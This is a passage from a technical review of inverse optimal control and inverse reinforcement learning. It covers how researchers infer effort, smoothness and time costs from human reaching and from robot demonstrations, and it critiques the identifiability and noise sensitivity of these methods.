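Aghasadeghi and Bretl simulated a point moving across a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The cost consisted of six features that assigned higher cost to some regions than others, a penalty for missing the goal, a penalty for ending with nonzero speed, and the control cost. They used one optimal demonstration and 50 paths sampled around it. Their algorithm finds the weights that make the demonstration most likely among the sampled paths, computes the best path under those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats.

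The general method can learn the control weight, but in this simulation Aghasadeghi and Bretl treated the control weight and both end-point weights as known and learned only the other six. They report that the estimates improved with repetition and call the results preliminary. The results show that the algorithm can learn which regions are heavily penalized when it is given the correct control weight, which is much easier than learning both.

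*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) applied a related method to robot arms. The method learned one cost function for choosing among the joint angles that put the hand in the same place, and another for planning grasping and manipulation movements. The demonstrations only had to be better than nearby alternatives, and the method outperformed earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems.

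Kalakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm learns the control weight. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, describe its control cost as one feature among the others, with its own weight. The form of the control cost is still fixed, and it determines which alternative paths the algorithm considers. The algorithm samples smooth variations of each demonstration and looks for weights that give the demonstration a lower cost than the variations. It also penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push the less useful ones to zero. A control weight of zero would therefore mean that the term added too little to the fit, not necessarily that movement had no cost.

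Mainprice and colleagues used the algorithm to predict how people reach when they assemble something next to a partner. Their model of the body had 23 joint angles, and they recorded movements but no forces. The "control cost" therefore penalized acceleration, which measures smoothness and only indirectly effort. The learned costs predicted reaches better than the comparison methods in most cases. The researchers acknowledge that the true cost can't be inferred from the weights if the analyst left it out of the candidate costs, and they say their aim was prediction.

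### Guided cost learning and its torque penalty

All these methods compare the demonstrations with a sample of other paths, and the choice of sample matters. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let the robot generate better samples as it learned. The robot tries the task with its current controller, the algorithm updates the cost to separate the demonstrations from the attempts, and the controller then improves under the new cost. No one has to supply a model of the robot's dynamics or a list of features, because a neural network learns the task cost from the robot's state. The total cost at each step is

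‖Ay + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where y is the output of the network and u contains the torques. The algorithm learns A, b and the network, which together have between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks. But the torque weight w is fixed.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot's seven-joint arm. People guided the arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The first task was to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. The robot succeeded every time with this method, whereas it never did with the method from *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011). A hand-written cost function made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

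The second task was to pour 15 almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate with a camera. The robot got 84.7% of them into the cup, compared with 10% for the older method. When the researchers trained a new controller from scratch with the learned cost, the figure fell to 34%, while the success rate on the plate task stayed at 100%. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and that it can be better to keep the controller and discard the cost.

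Good performance at a task such as pouring almonds doesn't establish that the cost is right, let alone its division into task and effort. This is fine for the robot but a problem for anyone who wants to infer a person's goals from such a cost. The published tests remove other parts of the method but don't vary w. The demonstrations probably couldn't have revealed w anyway, because a person who guides a robot's arm by hand doesn't choose its motor torques.

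In one test directly relevant to the scale of the cost, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations by a simulated point mass from known distributions and tried to recover those distributions. Sampling near the demonstrations overrepresents some paths, and importance weights correct for this by giving less weight to the paths the sampler produces most often. Earlier work, including that of Aghasadeghi and Bretl and of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, had suggested omitting these weights. Without them, the algorithm still recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variance. Since the spread of the paths determines the scale of a maximum-entropy cost, omitting the weights can affect the inferred cost in the same way as a tremor in the demonstrator's movements.

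Later work has looked for better comparison paths. Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match the demonstrations one short stretch at a time, which suits noisy systems whose dynamics are available only as a black box. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) generates paths by solving an optimal control problem instead of sampling them at random, much as Aghasadeghi and Bretl did when they added the best path in each round. The method needs fewer samples because these paths are more informative, and it can adjust how much each one counts. Given the point-mass result, these adjustments might also change the size of the inferred weights, which is worth checking.

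## Reaching to a bar: learning energy and smoothness weights together

An analyst can list several candidate costs and learn all their weights from the same recordings, instead of fixing the control cost or tying it to noise. In the best-known attempt with arm movements, *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* by Berret and colleagues, people reached for a vertical bar. Their movements looked like a compromise between saving mechanical energy and keeping the joints moving smoothly. However, later analyses of the same recordings find little sign that people were saving energy, and people who choose between movements seem to care about neither energy nor smoothness.

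### Why a bar

When the target is a point, very different costs can predict nearly the same reach. For instance, minimising hand jerk and minimising the rate of change of joint torques both give almost straight paths between two points on a tabletop. When the target is a vertical bar, the hand can touch it at any height, and the best height depends on the cost being minimised.

Suppose that cost A is lowest for a reach that ends 10 cm above the shoulder and cost B for one that ends at 40 cm, and that each rises with the squared distance from its best height. Someone who minimises

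w_A(h − 10)² + w_B(h − 40)²

touches the bar at h = (10w_A + 40w_B)/(w_A + w_B). If they touch it at 20 cm, A has twice the weight of B. If the experimenter had painted a dot at 20 cm, everyone would have ended there, whatever their weights.

Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to sit in front of the bar, look at it, close their eyes and touch it with a fingertip in one quick movement. Nobody told them where on the bar to aim. The bar stood at 85% of arm's length from the shoulder and was 2.5 metres high, so people couldn't see its ends without moving their heads. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 reaches.

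Participants could have touched the bar almost anywhere, but most kept returning to the same region. The vertical standard deviation of their endpoints was 4.5 cm, only about 5% of the length they could reach. The preferred height depended on the starting posture. The fingertip usually took a curved path, which bowed upwards from four of the postures and downwards from the fifth.

### Eight candidate costs

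The model is a two-joint arm that moves in a vertical plane and must support its own weight. The motor command μ sets the second derivative of each joint torque, so torques can't jump. Berret and colleagues took eight costs from earlier work on arm movements. In the formulas below, x and y are the fingertip's coordinates, θ the joint angles, τ the joint torques and M the arm's inertia matrix. Each prime marks a rate of change.

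| Candidate cost | Quantity added up over the movement |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | x‴² + y‴² |
| Joint jerk | θ₁‴² + θ₂‴² |
| Joint acceleration | θ₁″² + θ₂″² |
| Torque change | τ₁′² + τ₂′² |
| Torque | τ₁² + τ₂² |
| Geodesic (shortest path, allowing for inertia) | √(θ′ᵀMθ′) |
| Energy (mechanical work) | abs(θ₁′τ₁) + abs(θ₂′τ₂) |
| Effort (size of the motor command) | μ₁² + μ₂² |

The effort cost is a control cost in the usual quadratic form, and the torque cost is close to being one. The energy cost is based on mechanical work, which is a poor measure of the effort needed to hold an arm still. An arm held out motionless does no mechanical work, so its energy cost is zero, but its torque cost grows with every second because the shoulder has to hold the arm up.

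This list has no task cost; the model instead requires the finger to reach the bar and stop there. The fit can therefore show how people trade energy against smoothness, but not how much they care about touching the bar. It also takes each movement's duration from the recording, so it doesn't measure the cost of time.

### The bilevel method

Berret and colleagues fitted the weights for each participant with a bilevel method that Mombaur and colleagues had developed for walking.

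1. Pick a value for each of the eight weights. None may be negative, and one stays at 1 because only the ratios matter.
2. Solve the optimal control problem with these weights, once for each starting posture. This gives five simulated reaches.
3. Compare each simulated fingertip path with the participant's average path from the same posture. The error is the largest distance between the two paths plus the largest difference, at any one instant, in how far the simulated and the recorded finger are from a straight line between the ends of their paths.
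4. Average the error over the five postures, use it to pick better weights, and return to step 2 until the error stops falling.

The search in step 4 can't rely on derivatives, because the simulated reaches are only approximately optimal and the error is slightly noisy as a function of the weights. One round could take a few minutes, and the search needed a few hundred rounds. It may also stop at weights that are only locally best. Berret and colleagues restarted it from different initial weights and found the results quite stable, but this doesn't prove that no other mixture fits as well.

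The error also depends only partly on timing. The distance between the paths doesn't depend on when the finger passes each point, but the curvature part does, because it compares the two movements at the same instant. A simulated finger that follows the right path at the wrong speed therefore has an error if the path is curved, and almost none if it is nearly straight. Berret and colleagues fitted positions rather than speeds because motion capture measures positions most reliably. This choice matters when later studies score the same weights on joint angles at each instant.

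### A mixture of energy and smoothness

For 15 of the 20 participants, the fitted cost consisted mainly of mechanical energy and joint acceleration. Averaged over all participants, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35%. The effort and torque-change costs contributed almost nothing, so the usual kind of control cost, a sum of squared commands, had no visible role in these reaches.

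The error, taken as the average of the path and curvature parts, ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm across participants, with a mean of 3.6 cm. Two participants' fitted cost functions contained no energy term. These two had also varied their endpoints most, one of them over the whole bar, and Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who aren't saving energy. The result might also be an artefact of averaging, because the method fits a person's average path, and when the endpoints are scattered over the whole bar, that average may be a reach the person hardly ever made.

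Percentages of total cost are easier to compare than weights, which depend on units. For one typical participant, the geodesic cost had a noticeable weight but made up less than 1% of the total. But percentages don't measure influence either, so an energy share of 40% doesn't mean that energy determines 40% of the movement. In the example with costs A and B, A has twice the weight of B, yet at 20 cm it contributes 200 to the total and B contributes 400. Now suppose that every reach to the bar adds an extra 1,000 to A before weighting. A's share rises from a third to 85%, but the person still touches the bar at 20 cm because the extra amount is the same at every height. Real reaches probably include some fixed amount like this, because the arm has to get to the bar whatever height it touches.

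A better test is to see what each cost predicts by itself. Berret and colleagues simulated every recorded reach with each single cost, and also with a hybrid that gave energy ten times the weight of joint acceleration. They kept this ratio the same for everyone. Joint acceleration alone gave the most accurate endpoints, about 5 cm from the recorded ones on average, compared with 8 cm for the hybrid, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for effort.

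The hybrid did better on the shape of the path. From two of the postures, people's paths bowed slightly upwards. Joint acceleration alone predicted paths that bowed clearly downwards, and energy alone predicted paths that bowed upwards too much. Combining the two gave about the right curve, and the hybrid also had the smallest area between simulated and recorded paths overall. No combination of the other candidates could reproduce this upward bow without energy.

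This is decent evidence that no single cost on the list is enough. The evidence for the specific 10:1 mixture is weaker. The ratio came from the same participants whose reaches the hybrid was tested on, although tuning only one number left little room for overfitting. People also spent more of the reach decelerating than the hybrid predicted.

The total cost also changes little over parts of the bar, so people could touch it some way from the best height with almost no increase in the total. In the two-cost example (without the extra 1,000), touching the bar at 24 cm instead of 20 cm raises the total by only 8%. An analyst who took 24 cm as the best height would conclude that A has 1.14 times the weight of B, rather than twice. Averaging 20 reaches removes most of this error if it is random, but not if a person consistently settles for a height that is good enough.

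### The optimality-residual method

An optimality-residual method needs none of the repeated simulations that make a bilevel fit slow. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, derive a version for movements in continuous time. The system changes at the rate f(x, u), and the total cost is the integral of cᵀφ(x, u), where φ lists the candidate costs and c their weights. Optimal control theory combines these into

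H = cᵀφ(x, u) + pᵀf(x, u)

where p measures how much the cost still to come would rise if the state were slightly different. On an optimal movement, two conditions hold at every instant:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x and ∂H/∂u = 0

The analyst inserts the recorded x and u. The only unknowns left are the weights c and the curve p, and both appear linearly. For a real movement the two sides won't match exactly, so the analyst looks for the c and p that minimize the squared mismatch summed over the movement. As with the bilevel method, the analyst has to fix the overall size of the weights by convention. The whole calculation consists of one differential equation and one least-squares problem.

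For the one-state pointer of the earlier sections, whose speed the hand sets directly, the conditions reduce to a single equation. If the cost is qx² + ru², then

r · (acceleration of the pointer) = q · (position of the pointer)

Suppose a person starts 10 cm from the mark and brings the pointer back with a gain of 2. The pointer's position is 10e^(−2t) and its acceleration is always four times its position, so we can find q/r = 4 without a simulation.

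### What a small wobble does

Johnson and colleagues assume perfect measurements. In their simulations, the new method was faster than three older ones and recovered the true cost more accurately when that cost contained a small extra term missing from the candidate terms. Real recordings also contain measurement noise, which is a much bigger problem for the method.

A wobble of a tenth of a millimetre, ten times a second, added to two seconds of the pointer recording would be too small to notice in a plot of position. But its acceleration reaches 39 cm/s², about as much as the pointer's true acceleration at the start, and the residual method uses acceleration. If the analyst sets r to 1 and fits q, the ratio q/r comes out at 3.7, which is fairly accurate. If the analyst instead sets q to 1 and fits r, the ratio comes out at about 20. The choice of which weight to set to 1, which was harmless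 with perfect data, now changes the result by a factor of about five.

A bilevel fit to the same recording compares positions, which the wobble hardly affects, and gives a ratio of 4.0. Smoothing the recording first would help the residual method, but the analyst would then have to decide which rapid changes are noise and which belong to the movement.

The same weakness appears with simulated arms. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite work by Colombel and colleagues on a two-joint arm, where noise of only 0.1° in the joint angles led to large errors in both the weights and the movements they predict. They also cite a proof that the estimate is statistically inconsistent when the data are noisy, so collecting more recordings of the same quality may not bring it closer to the truth. They add that studies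 with this method rarely solve the optimal control problem again with the recovered weights, which is the obvious way to detect such errors. They think nobody should use the method in its current form on human movement.

### Searching for the movement and the weights together

The residual method applies the optimality conditions to the noisy recording, which can't satisfy them. Bečanović and colleagues instead apply them to a separate, predicted movement, which must satisfy them exactly, and minimise the distance between this movement and the recording. A single search adjusts the weights and the predicted movement together. Noise in the recording only adds to the distance, much as it does in a bilevel fit.

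The test used a simulated arm made of two rods, each one metre long and weighing one kilogram, that reached for a fixed point in 1.2 seconds. The five candidate costs were similar to those for the bar. The noise in each joint ranged from 0.1° to 10°. The single-level search took 0.549 seconds on average, 15 times faster than a standard bilevel search, which took 8.240 seconds. The error in the recovered joint angles grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.37°.

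At most noise levels, the weights were also close to the true ones. At some levels they were clearly wrong, even though the predicted movement was right. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to candidate costs that are nearly interchangeable, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. A faster search can't fix this, because the recording doesn't contain the information needed to tell such costs apart. The team expects that fitting several recordings at once would help.

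The test was also easy in some respects. The simulated person minimised a weighted sum of the five candidates, and the model had no torque or joint-angle limits, which this version of the method can't handle. The optimality conditions can also hold for a movement that doesn't give the lowest possible weighted sum, or even for one that locally maximises it. That didn't happen here, but it might with a more complicated body.

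### Weights that change during the reach

Two recent studies have reanalysed the bar recordings with weights that can vary during a reach. The idea is plausible, since someone might care about speed at first and about precision near the target. But a model with more weights will fit better even if people's costs never change.

In the pointer example, if r = 1 and q can change at every instant, the optimality condition becomes q = acceleration/position. Any path on which the pointer's acceleration always points away from the mark is then optimal for some sequence of non-negative values of q, given where the path starts and ends. This includes every path on which the pointer slows down steadily as it approaches the mark. We would therefore learn nothing about the person from a perfect fit.

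The most useful comparison comes from Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used a maximum-entropy method with seven candidate costs and divided each reach into one, six or eight sections with separate weights, which means 7, 42 or 56 weights for each posture. They learned the weights from ten of one person's reaches and predicted that person's other ten, and then the reaches of a second person. The typical errors in the joint angles, averaged over the postures, were:

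| Reaches | 1 section | 6 sections | 8 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for learning | 10.4° | 6.4° | 5.6° |
| Same person, new reaches | 10.9° | 7.7° | 7.0° |
| Second person | 11.5° | 7.9° | 8.2° |

Errors on new reaches fell from 10.9° to 7.0°, so the extra weights were not only fitting noise. The step from six to eight sections is less convincing, because it made the predictions for the second person slightly worse. For reaches from one of the five postures, letting the weights change brought almost no benefit, as errors on new reaches were 3.0° with one section and 2.8° with eight.

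Even so, the new reaches started from the same posture and went to the same bar. Averaging the ten training reaches, without any theory of costs, would probably predict the other ten quite well too. The results show that people's reaches have a regular shape that one set of constant weights misses. This may be because the cost changes during the reach. It may also be because the candidates leave out a constant cost, since the weights of the other costs could vary to make up for it.

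To separate these explanations, an analyst would have to predict reaches in a new situation. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes some way in this direction by using a single set of changing weights to explain all five postures and all 15 people it analyses. But the weights can change every two samples. At the original rate of 100 samples per second, a 0.7-second reach would have 35 sections and 245 weights to describe 140 joint angles.

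The average error was 9.6° with separate weights for each person and posture, compared with 15.4° for the constant weights from the original bar study. The paper reports an error of 11.2° for the single set of weights, a reduction of more than 27%. This figure seems to be a mistake, because the overall errors the paper gives are identical to those it lists for one posture in the analysis with separate weights. Averaging the paper's results for the five postures gives 12.5° against 15.7°, a reduction of about 20%. Most of the gain comes from the posture with a straight arm, where the error fell from 16.2° to 7.8°. In three of the other postures, it fell by about 2° or less.

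When each person had their own weights for all postures, the average error was 12.5°, the same as with one cost for everybody. This fits the idea that people share a way of reaching, whether or not the weights really change over time.

The original and new weights were fitted to different measurements, however, so the comparison isn't direct. The original weights were fitted to fingertip position, and timing counted only through the curvature part of the error. The new ones were fitted to joint angles and velocities, and the score is the error in joint angles. The study doesn't fit constant weights with its own method. Mehrdad and colleagues did, and got 10.4° for the person they studied, but with separate weights for each posture and data from only two people. It is therefore still unclear how much of the improvement over the original weights comes from letting the weights change.

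### What happened to energy

In both reanalyses, joint acceleration dominates, with the highest weights near the beginning and end of the reach. In the later one, torque change also makes a smaller contribution in the middle. Energy made up 40% of the cost in the original study but contributes little in either reanalysis.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers two explanations. The first is that the original study fixed one weight at 1, which may have constrained the others. This is doubtful, since fixing one weight only sets the scale unless its true value is zero. The second is that with errors of 15°, many different mixtures fit about equally badly, so the energy share may never have been identifiable. This is more serious, though Berret and colleagues did have a specific reason to include energy, because the paths from two postures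 bowed upward.

The two sides also seem to define energy differently. The original formula adds up the absolute power at each joint. The formula in the reanalyses, as written, first adds the power at the two joints and then takes the absolute value. If the shoulder produces 2 watts while the elbow absorbs 2 watts, the original energy cost grows by 4 joules per second and the new one doesn't grow. Reaches in which one joint drives and the other brakes would have little energy cost under the new formula, which may make it worse at explaining them. Refitting the recordings with the original formula would show whether the difference matters.

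### Asking people to choose

All these weights come from the movements themselves. The robot-handle experiment from the first section, reported in *What makes a reach movement effortful?* (Morel, Ulbrich and Gail, 2017), instead measured effort by letting people choose between movements. Participants tried two movements against a resisting force and then had to repeat whichever they found less effortful, so a careless answer meant more work. A computer adjusted the force on one movement until the participant found both equally effortful.

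In the first experiment, 17 people compared movements of different lengths that took the same time. Morel and colleagues found that the force at which movements felt equally effortful differed by 0.3 newtons between the short and the long movement, which was not statistically significant. If effort were mechanical work, the force would have differed by 3.2 newtons, because moving the handle 160 mm against 6 newtons takes as much work as moving it 120 mm against 8 newtons or 200 mm against 4.8 newtons. Duration made a large difference. A movement of 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt about as effortful as one of less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons.

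A second experiment, with 16 other people, measured how effort grows with force. Participants compared one movement with two identical movements in a row, which were assumed to take twice the effort of one. If effort were proportional to force, two movements against 9 newtons would match a single movement against 18. For the two participants whose results the paper shows in detail, the matching single movements were against 12 and 14 newtons. Quadratic growth predicts 12.7 newtons, or slightly more if moving without resistance also takes some effort. Across the group, the best-fitting exponent was about 2, with a 95% interval from 1.56 to 2.48.

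The choices therefore point to squared force added up over time, which is the standard quadratic control cost. In the bar study, this kind of cost had almost no weight, and the energy and smoothness costs that did have weight fail to predict the choices. Covering 200 mm instead of 120 mm in the same time takes 67% more work against the handle and, with the same pattern of speeding up and slowing down, 2.8 times as much squared acceleration, but the participants didn't mind the longer distance.

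Part of the conflict may come from the forces involved. The handle resisted with the same force at any speed, and in a simple model of the arm this load was larger than the force needed for acceleration. When people reach for the bar, nothing resists them, so the main loads are the weight and inertia of their own arm. A squared-torque cost then favours strange movements, and in simulations by Bečanović and colleagues, an arm that minimises it first swings backwards to gain speed from gravity. Perhaps people count an external load as effort but have learned to discount the weight of their arm. Berret and colleagues tested a similar idea by separating the torques that hold the arm up from those that move it, but this didn't improve the predictions for the bar.

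It is also possible that smoothness shapes how people move without feeling like effort. A person who compares two movements afterwards may remember how hard they had to push but not how much their elbow accelerated. Their choices would then reflect only part of the total cost. Morel and colleagues conclude more cautiously that choosing and moving rely on partly overlapping costs. They think the choices are unlikely to be based on metabolic energy, because energy use grows with distance and, for a contracting muscle, roughly in proportion to force.

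Choices can provide inverse optimal control with the independent measure of effort that was missing in the reach for a cup. But a model of the bar task that kept the squared-force cost from the handle experiment fixed would predict the wrong reaches. It would be safer to measure choices and movements in the same people on the same task, for example by letting them choose between reaches to different heights on the bar.

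The handle experiment also complicates the measurement of time. Morel and colleagues made participants hold the handle still after a short movement so that every trial took equally long. Participants still preferred the short movements even though these saved no time, so impatience can't explain the preference.

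## Self-paced reaching: measuring the cost of time

The bar studies took the duration of each reach from the recording, so they couldn't explain why people moved at the speed they did. Under most effort costs, a slower reach always takes less effort, so explaining the speed also requires a cost of time. Berret and Jean (2016), in *Why Don't We Move Slower?*, showed how to calculate this cost from the durations that people choose. The analyst has to fix the effort cost first, and this choice can determine whether the cost of time seems to grow at a constant rate or at a rate that changes several-fold within a second.

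### From durations to prices

Suppose someone reaches for a target at their own pace. The total cost of taking T seconds is

C(T) = L(T) + G(T)

where L(T) is the least effort that covers the distance in exactly T seconds and G(T) is the cost of time. As in the reach for a cup, the effort saved by one more instant equals the price of that instant at the best duration, so

g(T) = −dL/dT

The analyst can calculate the right-hand side without knowing anything about G, using only an effort cost, a model of the arm and the solution of an ordinary fixed-duration optimal control problem.

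One reach gives the slope of the time penalty G at one duration. The experimenter finds the slope at other durations by varying the distance, because people take longer to reach further. Integrating the slope then gives G up to an unknown constant, its value at the shortest recorded duration. This constant doesn't affect which duration is best.

For a hand with a mass of 1 kg and an effort cost of squared acceleration, the first section's formulas give L = 12d²/T³ and g = 36d²/T⁴. Imagine a person whose reaches last 0.4 seconds plus one more second for every metre:

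| Distance | Duration | Price of time g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.5 s | 5.8 |
| 20 cm | 0.6 s | 11.1 |
| 40 cm | 0.8 s | 14.1 |
| 80 cm | 1.2 s | 11.1 |

The time penalty per second rises until 0.8 seconds and then falls. With this effort cost, it rises and then falls whenever durations lie on a straight line with a positive intercept, and it peaks at twice that intercept (here 2 × 0.4 seconds).

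Jean and Berret's lecture slides *Why don't we move slower?* (2014) give a shortcut for simple arm models. The cost of time equals the square of the control at the last instant of the optimal movement. In the example, the hand's final deceleration is 6d/T², and its square is again 36d²/T⁴.

The method assumes that effort and the time penalty add, and that the penalty depends only on elapsed time. Data of this kind can't test either assumption. Each duration comes from a single distance, so some curve g will perfectly fit any set of durations that increase with distance, even if people actually hurry more for far targets than for near ones. A test has to change the effort while keeping the distance the same, as the exoskeleton experiment in the next section does.

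### The shape of the cost of time

Earlier models simply assumed a shape for G. The simplest is linear, where every second has the same price. Another comes from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. Shadmehr, Orban de Xivry and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Discounting of Reward and the Cost of Time in Motor Control*, start from the idea that a movement puts the body in a more rewarding state, and that a reward loses value hyperbolically as it is delayed. A reward α that arrives after T seconds is then worth α/(1 + κT), where κ is the discount rate. The loss is G(T) = α − α/(1 + κT), and its slope is

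g(T) = ακ/(1 + κT)²

This price is highest at the start and falls from then on.

Berret and Jean calculated the cost per unit of time without assuming its shape. For saccades, the quick jumps of the eye, the accumulated cost G grew more and more slowly, which is consistent with hyperbolic discounting. For reaching, G was S-shaped, with the cost per unit of time rising steeply to a maximum and then declining more slowly.

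### What a wrong effort cost does to the price

Suppose that time really has a constant price k and that effort really is squared acceleration. The person then chooses durations for which 36d²/T⁴ = k. An analyst who believes that effort is squared jerk starts from L = 720d²/T⁵ instead, so the formula for the price becomes 3600d²/T⁶. The distance that the person covers in T seconds satisfies d² = kT⁴/36. Inserting this gives

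inferred g = 100k/T²

The factor of 100 does not matter, because the scale of the effort cost is arbitrary. But the inferred marginal cost of time now falls from 400k at half a second to 100k at one second, although the true value is constant. This decline resembles hyperbolic discounting, where the marginal cost of time falls as 1/T² once κT is large. The analyst could easily mistake it for evidence that people discount the reward of arriving, when it comes entirely from using the wrong effort cost.

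Conversely, if effort is really squared jerk but the analyst assumes squared acceleration, the analyst will estimate a constant time-penalty rate k as kT²/100, and the person will seem to become more impatient the longer a reach lasts.

An analyst can't detect either mistake from durations alone, but can from the speed of the hand during the reach. The highest speed in the best movement is 1.5 times the average speed if the effort cost is squared acceleration, and 1.875 times if it is squared jerk. An analyst should therefore check that an effort cost predicts the right movement at a fixed duration before using it to infer the cost of time. Berret and Jean proved that the cost of time is then unique for the class of problems they studied, and that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the inferred cost. Their class consists mainly of linear systems with one control and a quadratic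 cost, such as an eye or an arm that turns at a single joint. For the two-joint arm in the bar task, several mixtures of costs fitted about equally well, so an analyst would get several different costs of time.

### Thirty-eight people pointing at their own pace

*Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* applied the method to 38 young adults. They pointed with a straight arm that turned only at the shoulder, in a horizontal plane, so they could choose little besides their speed. The ten distances ranged from 5° to 95° of rotation. The targets were fairly large, at 3 cm across, and participants were told to move at a comfortable pace, with no requirement to be fast or accurate.

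Each block of 20 reaches lasted 75 seconds however fast the participant moved, so hurrying didn't let anyone leave earlier, and everyone spent the same time holding their arm up against gravity. If the blocks had ended after the twentieth reach, people with heavy arms might have hurried to rest sooner.

On average, a reach lasted 0.63 seconds plus 0.008 seconds per degree, or 0.67 seconds for the shortest distance and 1.39 for the longest. Participants' average speeds ranged from 20° to 84° per second. Vigour here means how little a person's reach duration grows with distance. Differences between people accounted for 72% of the variance in vigour, compared with 11% between sessions and 17% between blocks, so a person's pace in this task is fairly stable.

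The study then calculated a price curve for each participant and fitted it with

G(T) = α − α/(1 + (T/δ)^β)

α is the ceiling that the cost of time approaches in very long movements, δ is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. The average δ was 1.19 seconds and the average β was 5.5. With these values, the cost of time reaches 70% of its ceiling by 1.39 seconds, and the remaining 30% is extrapolated. The formula requires the cost of each additional moment to fall to zero in very long movements, but according to the study, this may not happen.

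### How much of the curve comes from the effort cost

The straight-line durations explain much of this shape. The cost of time should peak at twice the average intercept (1.26 seconds) with squared acceleration, and at 1.5 times the intercept (0.95 seconds) with squared jerk. The average fitted curve peaks between the two, at about 1.1 seconds, which makes sense because the study's effort cost combines squared torque with a squared-jerk term. The link between peak and intercept also explains why the intercepts accounted for 91% of the differences in δ between participants.

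The weight on jerk was small but had a large influence. It was chosen so that the simulated top speed would be about 1.87 times the average speed, close to the participants' 1.86. Minimizing jerk alone gives almost exactly 1.87, while minimizing squared torque alone would give 1.5 for an arm without friction.

To test how much the choice of control cost matters, we can compute the marginal cost of time from the average participant's durations under each one. It rises steeply at first under both, by a factor of about 20 for squared acceleration and 8 for squared jerk. Between its peak and the longest reach, it falls by less than 2% with squared acceleration but by 43% with squared jerk. Within this range, the steepening half of the S is therefore much better supported than the flattening half.

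### Boredom and heavy arms

The study also tested whether the cost-of-time curves were related to personality. People who are easily bored had steeper curves, and boredom proneness accounted for 24% of the variance in β but only 11% of the variance in vigour. Impulsivity had no significant relationship with any of the parameters.

The link with boredom remained when the study changed the effort cost, and still accounted for 20% of the variance when effort was jerk alone. Three traits and three parameters gave nine chances to find a link, but the p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. About three quarters of the variance remains unexplained, and the result needs to be replicated.

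The meaning of a steep curve is less clear. Straight lines fit the participants' durations very well, so a slope and an intercept capture almost everything we know about a person's timing. With a pure jerk cost, arm inertia plays no part, and all three parameters of the sigmoid must come from those two numbers. For exactly straight lines, β then depends only on the slope divided by the intercept. We could therefore restate the finding without a cost of time by saying that duration grows less with distance, relative to the intercept, in people who are easily bored. The cost of time is one explanation for this pattern, but β adds no independent evidence for it.

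People with heavier arms also had a higher ceiling α, with arm inertia accounting for 16% of the variance in the logarithm of α. This link disappeared when effort was modelled as jerk alone, which doesn't depend on inertia. The model makes such a link almost inevitable because squared torque grows with the square of inertia. If two people move at the same speed and one has 20% more inertia, that person's inferred time penalty is 44% higher. People with heavier arms didn't move more slowly here, so either they really valued time more, by just enough to cancel the extra effort, or people judge effort relative to their own arm. The second explanation seems much more likely, and the study describes the link as mainly a by-product of the modelling.

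### Could the price simply be constant?

An inaccurate effort cost might also explain the steep rise in the measured cost of time. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) measured the energy ten people used to swing both arms back and forth at five frequencies. The swings were smaller at higher frequencies, which kept mechanical power nearly constant at about 1.2 watts. If energy use depended only on mechanical work, it should have stayed nearly constant too, but it rose from 5.3 watts above rest at 0.58 swings per second to 19 watts at 1.36.

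Wong and colleagues attribute the increase to the energy the body uses to pump calcium when it switches muscles on and off. In their model, each contraction uses energy in proportion to how quickly the force changes. They added this force-rate cost to the cost of mechanical work and used the sum to predict single reaches. The predicted speed curves were smooth and bell-shaped, like those of real reaches. With a constant penalty per unit of time, the predicted durations also increased with distance roughly as people's do.

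For each type of effort, a constant penalty per unit of time makes a prediction about movement duration, which we can compare with the 38 people's average durations. Reach distances in that experiment varied by a factor of 19.

| Effort cost | Effort grows as | Predicted duration of a 95° reach, relative to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical work | d²/T² | 7.1 times |
| Squared acceleration | d²/T³ | 4.4 times |
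| Squared jerk | d²/T⁵ | 2.7 times |
| Force rate | d/T³ | 2.1 times |

The observed figure is 2.1, so a constant penalty per unit time fits badly with squared acceleration and quite well with force rate, although with force rate the predicted durations level off more with distance than the straight line does. If force rate were the only effort, the inferred penalty would double and then return to about its starting value, instead of rising 20-fold.

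But mechanical work also takes energy, and including it moves the prediction in the wrong direction. In the slowest swings, where each stroke took about as long as a typical reach in the pointing experiment, Wong and colleagues attribute 94% of the energy above rest to work. A model with their full energy cost may therefore still need a penalty that rises with time to explain such slow reaches. Refitting the 38 people's durations with the measured energy cost would show whether it does.

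### When the target is worth more

A cost of time that is a trait of the person should be the same for every target, whereas one that comes from discounting a reward should increase with the reward. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* cites many experiments in which people and animals moved faster towards more rewarding targets. Shadmehr et al. (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, use this as evidence that the nervous system can't be minimising energy alone. These results are also evidence against a single curve G for every target. At the least, the scale of the curve has to depend on the reward the person expects.

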